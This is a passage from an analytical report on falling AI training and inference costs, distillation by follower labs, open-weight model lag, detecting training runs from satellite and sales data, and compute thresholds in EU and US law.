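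A student can still sometimes outperform its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he credits much of this to good distillation from Opus. This can happen when the student trains only on the teacher's correct answers, which are better than the teacher's usual work. If a teacher solves a problem in only one attempt out of five, twenty attempts will include a correct one about 99% of the time. This method needs a reliable way to check answers. Further progress takes reinforcement learning, in which the student's own attempts use a lot of compute.

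### How far behind the followers are

Among models that trail the leading ones, researchers have best measured the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on its capabilities index and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

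"Clearly better" is a loose test because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. If its central score has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that leading companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

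The lag is longer than four months for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on some key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish may not cover the skills Amodei meant. Six months is probably a fairer general figure than four.

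A short lag doesn't show that the follower used little compute. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, five and a half months after GPT-5 scored 150. It used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of GPT-5's 6.6 × 10²⁵, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. But Kimi K3, the follower that came closest to the frontier, has 2.8 trillion parameters, by far the most of any open-weight model according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

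### How much of the catch-up is distillation?

US security agencies think most of the savings come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. It calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy and says it shortened development times and lowered costs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

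Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the resulting gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not say precisely how large they were. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial reason to rate those gains highly.

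Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thought DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. MiniMax had over 13 million and Moonshot 3.4 million. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, those two collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the similar dataset for Olmo 3. Their totals are enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably, but Lambert still doubted that distillation was a crucial factor. Working out how to add a teacher's outputs to a training recipe takes research, and the outputs sometimes make the student worse.

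His main reason was reinforcement learning. The model has to generate its own practice attempts, because the method adjusts how likely that model is to repeat what it just did. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and another company's model can't do it instead. By the summer, in *How distillation is used today*, Lambert thought distillation was losing importance as reinforcement learning grew. He thought it was mainly useful for getting a model started in a new field, such as the physics problems of the CritPt benchmark, where American companies are far ahead. He also pointed out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Claude Fable 5 had probably come too late to help train Kimi K3.

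Beren Millidge, whose own company trains on other models' outputs, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that cutting off access to such outputs wouldn't greatly hamper Chinese developers. American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to solve tasks and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies get much the same material from models because it is cheaper, and they could hire experts of their own. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples. It was less efficient to train and a little odd, but it learned to reason. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason without a teacher model, though training takes more compute. It is weaker evidence that pretraining can do without other models, since the web now contains a lot of text that models wrote.

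The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the short lag. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he argues that progress comes mainly from more and better data. Followers can distill data from a public service, but they can't distill training tricks or details of a network's design, so he reasons that they would be further behind if the tricks mattered most. The argument is good but incomplete, because followers can also buy data, or work out a method for themselves once they know it exists. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. An academic team came fairly close to DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months, using about half the compute, knowing only its broad outline and without a teacher model to distill from.

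In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho argued that distillation is the route that helps followers more than leaders, because a leader has no better model to learn from. New ideas don't favor followers, since companies with more compute can test more of them. Copying gives followers little advantage, since leaders also read everyone else's papers and hire their researchers. Ho guessed that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. Zhipu (now Z.AI) and MiniMax still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so distillation hasn't removed their need for research compute.

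Ho's guess seems about right. It fits the agencies' evidence that Chinese companies badly want these outputs, and Lambert's and Millidge's reasons for thinking the companies could manage with fewer.

### Closing off the teachers

Commercial developers have long forbidden customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Lambert knew of no action against any of the smaller developers who did so anyway. Companies have also hidden the most useful outputs. OpenAI's reasoning models don't show customers their full reasoning, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably from fear of distillation. Lambert says some Chinese developers still extract reasoning text by misusing the service, and that this explains why their models sometimes claim to be Claude.

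Anthropic has blocked access from some regions and looks for suspicious accounts by comparing network addresses and request records. The leading American companies agreed this year to work together against distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). But OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that Chinese companies were reaching its models through third-party routers, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported. The security agencies describe a gray market of proxies and software that switches to another route when a company blocks one. Some developers buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, which no check on accounts would catch.

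Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well these restrictions work. The open-weight lag grew from three months to four, but that could have many causes, including a wider gap in compute. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Kevin Xu expects that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, and worse for independent companies such as Moonshot than for large ones with their own data, such as ByteDance and Xiaomi. A company could keep its best model off the market, but it would lose the sales. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling access to its models soon.

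Restrictions on closed models also leave open models available as teachers. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read its full token probabilities and so distill it in the original sense, which customers of a closed model can't do. If every closed model became unavailable, followers would still have teachers about half a year behind the best models.

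## What would it cost, and how long would it take, to reach a given capability?

A yearly rate of decline is of little use for budgeting until it is applied to a particular training run. Two runs from 2025 make good starting points because one took about 130 times as much compute as the other. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose weights anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In July 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of.

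### From FLOP to chips, power and money

The number of chips a run needs depends on how fast each chip works in practice and how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips = FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds).

Analysts usually count chips in H100s, after the Nvidia chip that spread through AI data centers from 2023. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 can in theory do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations (FLOP) a second. Meta got 38 to 43% of that from 16,000 H100s while training Llama 3.1, so 40%, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip, is a fair assumption. Forethought puts the length of a state-of-the-art run at about three months. Over 100 days, one H100 would supply about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Matching the compute of the DeepSeek run in that time would take about 1,100 H100s, and matching Grok 4 would take about 145,000.

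We can estimate the power and capital cost per chip from a data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle. Epoch AI lists it as having the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. That works out to 1.57 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building and cooling. Renting an H100 costs roughly $2 to $3 an hour.

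| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| H100s for 100 days | 1,100 | 145,000 |
| Power | 1.7 megawatts | 230 megawatts |
| Rent for the run | $5 million to $8 million | $0.7 billion to $1.0 billion |
| Buying the chips and the building | $55 million | $7.2 billion |

A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the smaller run draws about as much power as 1,700 homes and the larger about as much as 230,000. Newer chips need less power for the same computation. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and says the largest sites are only now approaching a gigawatt. If Colossus 2 draws no more than that, it would use under 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which would cut both power figures by more than half.

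The rents agree fairly well with what is known about actual spending. DeepSeek claimed to have trained V3, the model from which V3.2-Exp descends, for $5.58 million, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. At the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed, that is about 2.8 million chip-hours, close to the 2.6 million calculated above. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives $500 million for Grok 4. That comes to about $1.44 per chip-hour, which is plausible for a company that owns its chips and doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit.

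### Projecting the two runs forward

The projections below use three rates for the fall in training-compute requirements: the older pretraining estimate of 3× a year, the central estimate of 10× a year since 2023, and Scher's 20× a year. They assume H100 chips running for 100 days, each rented at $2.50 an hour.

| Fall per year | Years after release | Chips to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Rent | Chips to match Grok 4 | Rent |
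|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1,100 | $6.6 million | 145,000 | $870 million |
| 3× | 1 | 370 | $2.2 million | 48,000 | $290 million |
| 3× | 2 | 120 | $730,000 | 16,000 | $96 million |
| 3× | 3 | 41 | $240,000 | 5,400 | $32 million |
| 10× | 1 | 110 | $660,000 | 14,500 | $87 million |
| 10× | 2 | 11 | $66,000 | 1,450 | $8.7 million |
| 10× | 3 | 1 | $6,600 | 145 | $870,000 |
| 20× | 1 | 55 | $330,000 | 7,200 | $43 million |
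| 20× | 2 | 3 | $16,000 | 360 | $2.2 million |
| 20× | 3 | 1, for 14 days | $800 | 18 | $110,000 |

Both models came out in the third quarter of 2025, so the one-year rows describe roughly the present. Magic's claimed run is near the 20× row for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The run used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $0.5 million, somewhat more than the $330,000 in the table. It produced only a base model.

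The three-year rows are much less reliable. If compute requirements fell 20× a year, a developer in 2028 could match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about half the compute used to train the largest GPT-2 in 2019. That seems very unlikely to be enough for a model that writes working software and answers graduate-level science questions. The rate would presumably slow long before then, but nobody knows at what point. The Grok 4 columns have an added uncertainty because nearly all the evidence for these rates comes from much smaller training runs.

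Cheaper hardware lowers the cost further. AI chips' performance per dollar has grown about 1.49× a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, so a 10× fall in FLOP in one year becomes a 15× fall in dollars. Grok 4 required 132 times as much compute as DeepSeek, so by the earlier formula for waiting times, its requirement falls to DeepSeek's level in ln 132 / ln g years.

| Fall in FLOP per year | Years until matching Grok 4 takes 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Fall in cost per year with cheaper chips | Years until it costs $6.6 million |
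|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.4 | 4.5× | 3.3 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 15× | 1.8 |
| 20× | 1.6 | 30× | 1.4 |

Better chips make little difference at the higher rates because better methods already provide most of the savings. Chip improvements also arrive unevenly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Rental prices depend on demand too, so a developer may see none of this gain when chips are scarce.

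### Spending a gain on time

A developer can also use a more efficient method to finish sooner. If the compute needed to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp falls tenfold, the developer can train for 100 days on 110 chips, or keep all 1,100 chips and finish in ten days. Either way the run takes 11,000 chip-days, and the chips cost the same to rent.

For a group with few chips, it can even be faster to wait. Suppose a group owns 100 H100s and wants to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. With the methods of 2025 it would need 1,100 days, or about three years. If it waits w years for better methods before starting, the total time in years is

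w + T × g^(−w),

where T is how long the run would take today and g is the yearly fall in the requirement. The total is smallest when the run itself takes 1/ln g years. That is about 330 days at 3× a year, 160 days at 10× and 120 days at 20×. Anyone facing a longer run than that would finish sooner by starting later. At 10× a year, the group should wait about ten months and then train for five, finishing in 15 months instead of 36. This assumes that the group learns of new methods as soon as anyone finds them, which is optimistic now that leading companies publish so little.

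More chips can shorten a run too, in principle. Colossus 2 could supply all of Grok 4's FLOP in about ten days if it worked at the assumed 40% of peak. Several things prevent a developer from shortening runs this way indefinitely:

- Training proceeds in steps. In each step the chips divide a batch of text among themselves, combine what they have learned and adjust the weights, and the next step can't start until the adjustment is finished. With more chips, each one handles less text per step and spends more of its time exchanging data. The developer can enlarge the batch to keep the chips busy, but beyond a certain size a larger batch improves the model little more than a smaller one.
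- The effect of a better method depends on what it saves. Needing less text means fewer steps, so the run gets shorter on the same chips. Needing a smaller network leaves the number of steps alone and reduces the work in each, and a large cluster may then sit partly idle.
- In reinforcement learning the model has to finish its attempt at a task before anyone can score it. A programming task that takes the model an hour still takes about an hour in a cluster ten times the size.
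- Large clusters break down more often. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who said that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had to train it across several. He named tolerance of faults as what the next tenfold increase would need.

The leading developers have mostly preferred a more capable model to an earlier one, so they have used longer training runs to get more compute out of the same chips. Their runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and on that trend they could last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions. One reason, from the waiting calculation, is that a run that long would finish later than one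 started after a short delay, even if the compute required fell by only 3× a year.

### Why the largest runs cost more every year

The cost of matching any particular model falls quickly, but the most expensive runs keep getting more expensive. Dario Amodei explained why in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, when the low price of DeepSeek's models had persuaded many investors that AI companies would need fewer chips. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. A method that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of reaching 40% from $10 million to $5 million.

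The company could keep the other $5 million. If it spends the full $10 million anyway, it reaches about 46%, because each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points in Amodei's example, so a doubling adds 20 × log₁₀ 2, or about 6. Amodei claims that companies always spend the full amount, and usually raise the budget too, because a smarter model is worth so much more. Efficiency gains then go entirely into better models, "limited only by the company's financial resources".

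He said every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, many of about 1.2×, some of about 2× and, very occasionally, one of about 10×. He guessed they totaled about 4× a year, up from the 1.68× implied by Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time. By that reckoning DeepSeek-V3 was unremarkable, because a model somewhat worse than the best American models of a year earlier should cost about eight times less to train, roughly 4× for the year and 2× for the lower quality.

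The spending figures support Amodei, although he runs a company that raises money to build larger models and was arguing for export controls that make sense only if chips still matter. Epoch AI finds that the compute for frontier training runs has grown 5× a year since 2020 and their cost 3.5× a year. These rates are consistent, because 5 divided by the 1.49× improvement in performance per dollar is about 3.4. An earlier Epoch AI study, which counted hardware and energy for the final run, found that costs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016 and projected runs costing over $1 billion by 2027. Most of the increase in compute comes from using more chips at once, with smaller contributions from longer runs and better chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

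DeepSeek also put its efficiency savings into a larger training run. Its V4 Pro, released in April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, two and a half times as much as V3.2-Exp, released seven months earlier.

A company trying to match last year's leading model benefits from both trends. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls 15× in a year while the leaders' largest budget grows 3.5×, the company needs about one-fiftieth of this year's leading budget. If methods improve 3× a year, it needs about one-sixteenth. Both estimates assume it has access to the same methods and data as everyone else.

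#### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Each GPT generation before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the last, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out about six months earlier.

According to Epoch AI, until 2024 developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then cut the pretraining compute needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, and the new methods would match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

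OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which might have produced something better still. Epoch AI thinks the company ran out of time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments, more practice tasks and more compute for each attempt at a task. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Running costs may also have played a part. Lockwood lists GPT-4.5 at 15 times the price of GPT-4o per input token and ten times the price per output token. Epoch AI doubts that cost was the deciding factor, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one.

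The saving was temporary because post-training started out so small. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could multiply post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would catch up with pretraining in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would take about as much compute as scaling up the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected the next flagship model, which it called "GPT-6", to take more compute than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good data or practice tasks.

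That forecast is still hard to check. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of its training compute. A year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. If the 5× trend had continued, someone would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly than the trend, or companies have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate them. The second explanation seems more likely to me than it would have a few years ago, but public information isn't enough to tell.

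The most expensive model is also often not the best one. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's far larger Llama 4 Behemoth didn't clearly outperform them.

### Costs outside the final run

Every dollar figure so far covers one successful training run by people who already know how to do it. PYMNTS reported that Bank of America called DeepSeek's $5.58 million figure misleading because it left out the costs of research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data. Amodei accepted the figure as the cost of the final run. But DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips from the H100's generation, which he valued at about $1 billion. He was not certain of the report, and those chips served many projects besides V3.

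Experiments are usually the largest cost missing from estimates of what it takes to reach a given capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025, based on press projections and its own assumptions about how fast chips lose value. GPT-4.5's final training run probably cost between $200 million and $500 million, at most a tenth of the 2024 total. Epoch AI found that most of the compute OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest covered final training runs and serving customers.

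Staff are also a large expense. For GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and a few similar models, Epoch AI's 2024 study put hardware at 47 to 67% of the development cost (including experiments), research staff at 29 to 49%, and energy at 2 to 6%. The full paper, by Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), also separates out the servers around the chips, at 15 to 22%, and the network connecting them, at 9 to 13%.

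These shares limit how far better methods can cut the total. Suppose a project spends 60% of its budget on hardware, 35% on staff and 5% on energy. If the compute requirement falls tenfold for both the experiments and the final run, hardware and energy shrink to 6.5% of the old budget while staff stay at 35%. The total falls to 41.5% of the old budget, a 2.4-fold reduction. Another tenfold fall would save only a little more. A group that copies published methods needs fewer people and fewer experiments, which is a large part of why followers spend so much less. In the cheapest rows of the projection, though, renting the compute costs less than one engineer's monthly salary.

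Post-training and data are harder to price. In January 2025 Amodei thought turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 had probably been very cheap. He also said companies were working to increase spending on this stage to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. A developer trying to match an existing model may now find it harder to get good practice tasks and worked examples than to get chips.

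### The price of running a model

Training a model is a one-time cost, but running it costs money for every answer. In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (September 2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a fixed level of performance had fallen about 13× a year since 2023. They used five benchmarks in mathematics, science, chess and puzzle games, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes. For each date, they found the cheapest model that could reach a given score and calculated its cost per question. That cost depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, so a model that reasons at length doesn't look cheaper than it is.

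One striking example is OpenAI's o3, which scored 75% on GPQA, adjusted for guessing, at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in price. That is about 80× a year, far above the average. Part of the fall came from pricing decisions, since OpenAI cut Luna's input price by 80% at the end of July (Willison, 2026).

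The cost of a given score falls about 66% a quarter (roughly 75× a year) when a model first reaches it, but 32% a quarter (roughly 5× a year) two years later, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit rather than better methods. Tuning models to benchmarks probably also exaggerates the trend, since prices fell more slowly on the tests that Epoch AI had randomized to make tuning harder.

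Other measurements give lower rates. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a fixed benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates that posted token prices for models that stayed on sale fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. After adjusting for the rising quality of new models, it finds that prices fell about 1.6× a year. New models mostly enter at a similar price but offer more capability, which the index values by what more capable models cost at the time. Emberson and Roodman instead measure the savings of a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough.

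Few customers do that. American businesses paid $0.68 per million tokens in September 2026, down from $1.15 in March, according to figures from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, reported by Fortune (2026). The price fell partly because businesses moved to weaker models, with frontier models' share of their usage falling from 53% to 45% within about a month.

The cost of running frontier models is rising for the same reason as the cost of training them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose 3× to 18× a year, as developers made the models larger and had them reason for longer. A group that needs only last year's capabilities avoids that increase. A million GPQA questions would have cost $300,000 at o3's price and cost $400 at Luna's. A group running its own model would pay for chips instead of tokens. It would be unlikely to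 keep those chips as busy as OpenAI does, so each answer would cost more.

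## Would a much cheaper training run still be noticed?

Training Grok 4 took as much computation as about 145,000 H100 chips can do in 100 days. A company can't gather that many chips without dealing with chip makers, builders, a power company and local officials, who all keep records, some of them public. A run with a thousandth of the computation would need about 145 chips for the same 100 days, and those fit in one room.

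### What outsiders can see of a large run

The best public evidence comes from satellite images of buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers behind its database of AI data centers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports or social media, and then look for it in satellite images. Cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Data centers in the United States also normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the public permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each.

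Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the researchers can estimate a site's power from its cooling:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is what the computers draw, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building listed a water flow that works out to about 212 megawatts. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They now expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. From the IT power and the types of chips the owner has been buying, they estimate the likely number of chips.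 Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole Omaha site at 237 megawatts and about 199,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat more than a run like Grok 4 would need.

Chip sales provide a second signal. In January 2026, Epoch AI used financial reports and analysts' figures to estimate that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Sales figures help show how many chips a large company owns, but not how it uses them. Cloud companies know more because they bill each customer for particular chips and hours, but governments don't routinely see those bills. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to find out how China is using compute, the US government needs a "know your customer" scheme that would require companies to identify the users of their chips.

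None of these signals shows a training run directly. The same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and Epoch AI often can't tell which AI company is renting a site or how much of it the company is using. Outsiders mostly see the capacity to train, and learn about the training itself when the developer discloses it.

Epoch AI's database is also incomplete. It covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, ranging from under 50 megawatts to just over 1,000 each. Epoch estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Some of the rest is probably easy enough to see, since Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and is still extending its coverage outside the United States. But it also warns that it may have missed many data centers under 100 megawatts.

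### From hundreds of megawatts to a few machines

A site that draws hundreds of megawatts produces every signal, most of them early. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so an observer has a year or more of notice. These sites are also getting easier to see, because the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

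Satellite images can still reveal a lot about a site that draws tens of megawatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia where Huawei began clearing land in October 2023, after an official ceremony. It estimates that the first building, which draws 42 megawatts, began operating in June 2025. Some of the cooling fans had left colored smears in the satellite image, which happens when the blades are turning. In March 2026, what looked like water vapor was visible above the cooling towers. The building holds the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier for costs, it could supply 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That equals Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, so a building of this size could train a model that was among the best in the world in 2025. However, this site was easy to find because of the ceremony and Huawei's own disclosures.

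Overhead imagery is not much use for finding a training run that draws only a few megawatts. Training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would take about 1,100 H100s and 1.7 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider even 5,000 H100s, which draw about 6 megawatts, too small for power to be a useful sign. The world has around 500 data centers with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' power use when they wrote. Sales totals don't help either, since 1,100 chips are about 1/14,000 of those in use. The remaining evidence is individual invoices, cloud accounts, and what the developer and its staff disclose. A cloud company would normally know something about a customer who spends $6.6 million, the estimated rent for this run.

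If the requirement falls 10× a year, the same capability would take 11 chips and about 17 kilowatts two years later, roughly what 17 American homes use. No physical signal would set such a run apart from ordinary computing. A developer buying hardware would need only two servers, and one renting it would have a cloud account that looks like thousands of others. Someone who knows about the run might still report it. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs and interviews among the most widely useful ways to check compliance, and these don't depend on the size of the cluster, though a small project has fewer potential whistleblowers.

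The power needed for a given capability falls faster than the FLOP because newer chips use less energy per operation. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this efficiency improves about 1.6× a year. If the FLOP needed falls 10× a year, the power needed falls 16×, and if the FLOP falls 3×, the power falls about 5×. Matching Grok 4 took about 230 megawatts in mid-2025. If these rates hold, that would drop below 6 megawatts after 16 months at the faster rate, which is about now, or after 28 months at the slower one.

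### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties on the developer. Requiring developers to report makes up for some of the missing physical evidence. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high impact capabilities", which puts the model in the class with "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model doesn't belong in that class. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) explains that developers in this class must also evaluate their models, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers since 2 August 2026, according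 to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

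These figures correspond to fairly modest clusters. Over 100 days, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s and 4.5 megawatts, and 10²⁶ takes ten times as much. The EU threshold is therefore already below the size at which satellites help, and the Commission depends on developers to count honestly. Some well-known models are below the thresholds too, if the published estimates are right:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California, New York) |
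|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ (pretraining) | Only with post-training | No |

Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so by that measure the EU threshold covered GPT-5's level of ability for less than six months.

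A fixed compute threshold loses coverage in this way because it counts only FLOP, while a model's abilities also depend on its training methods and data. GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. Even if the compute needed to match it fell only 3× a year, it would be 27 times lower after three years, so a developer could now build an equally capable model without coming near the threshold.

Growing budgets, by contrast, increase the number of models covered. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. He called the threshold outdated and wrote that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but had not received a commitment. No single number can work for long both as a threshold that singles out the few leading developers, which has to rise with their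 budgets, and as one that catches every model with some fixed dangerous ability, which has to fall as methods improve.

The EU law allows its thresholds to be raised or lowered. The Commission must amend them when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" (full wording at ai-act-law.eu). It does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave a threshold of 10²⁵ in September 2026. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but they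 take effect only if the legislature passes them.

The Commission's power to designate individual models seems more durable than any revised compute threshold, because it doesn't depend on how much compute the developer used. But the Commission has to know about a model before it can designate it.

### The case that oversight based on compute will fail

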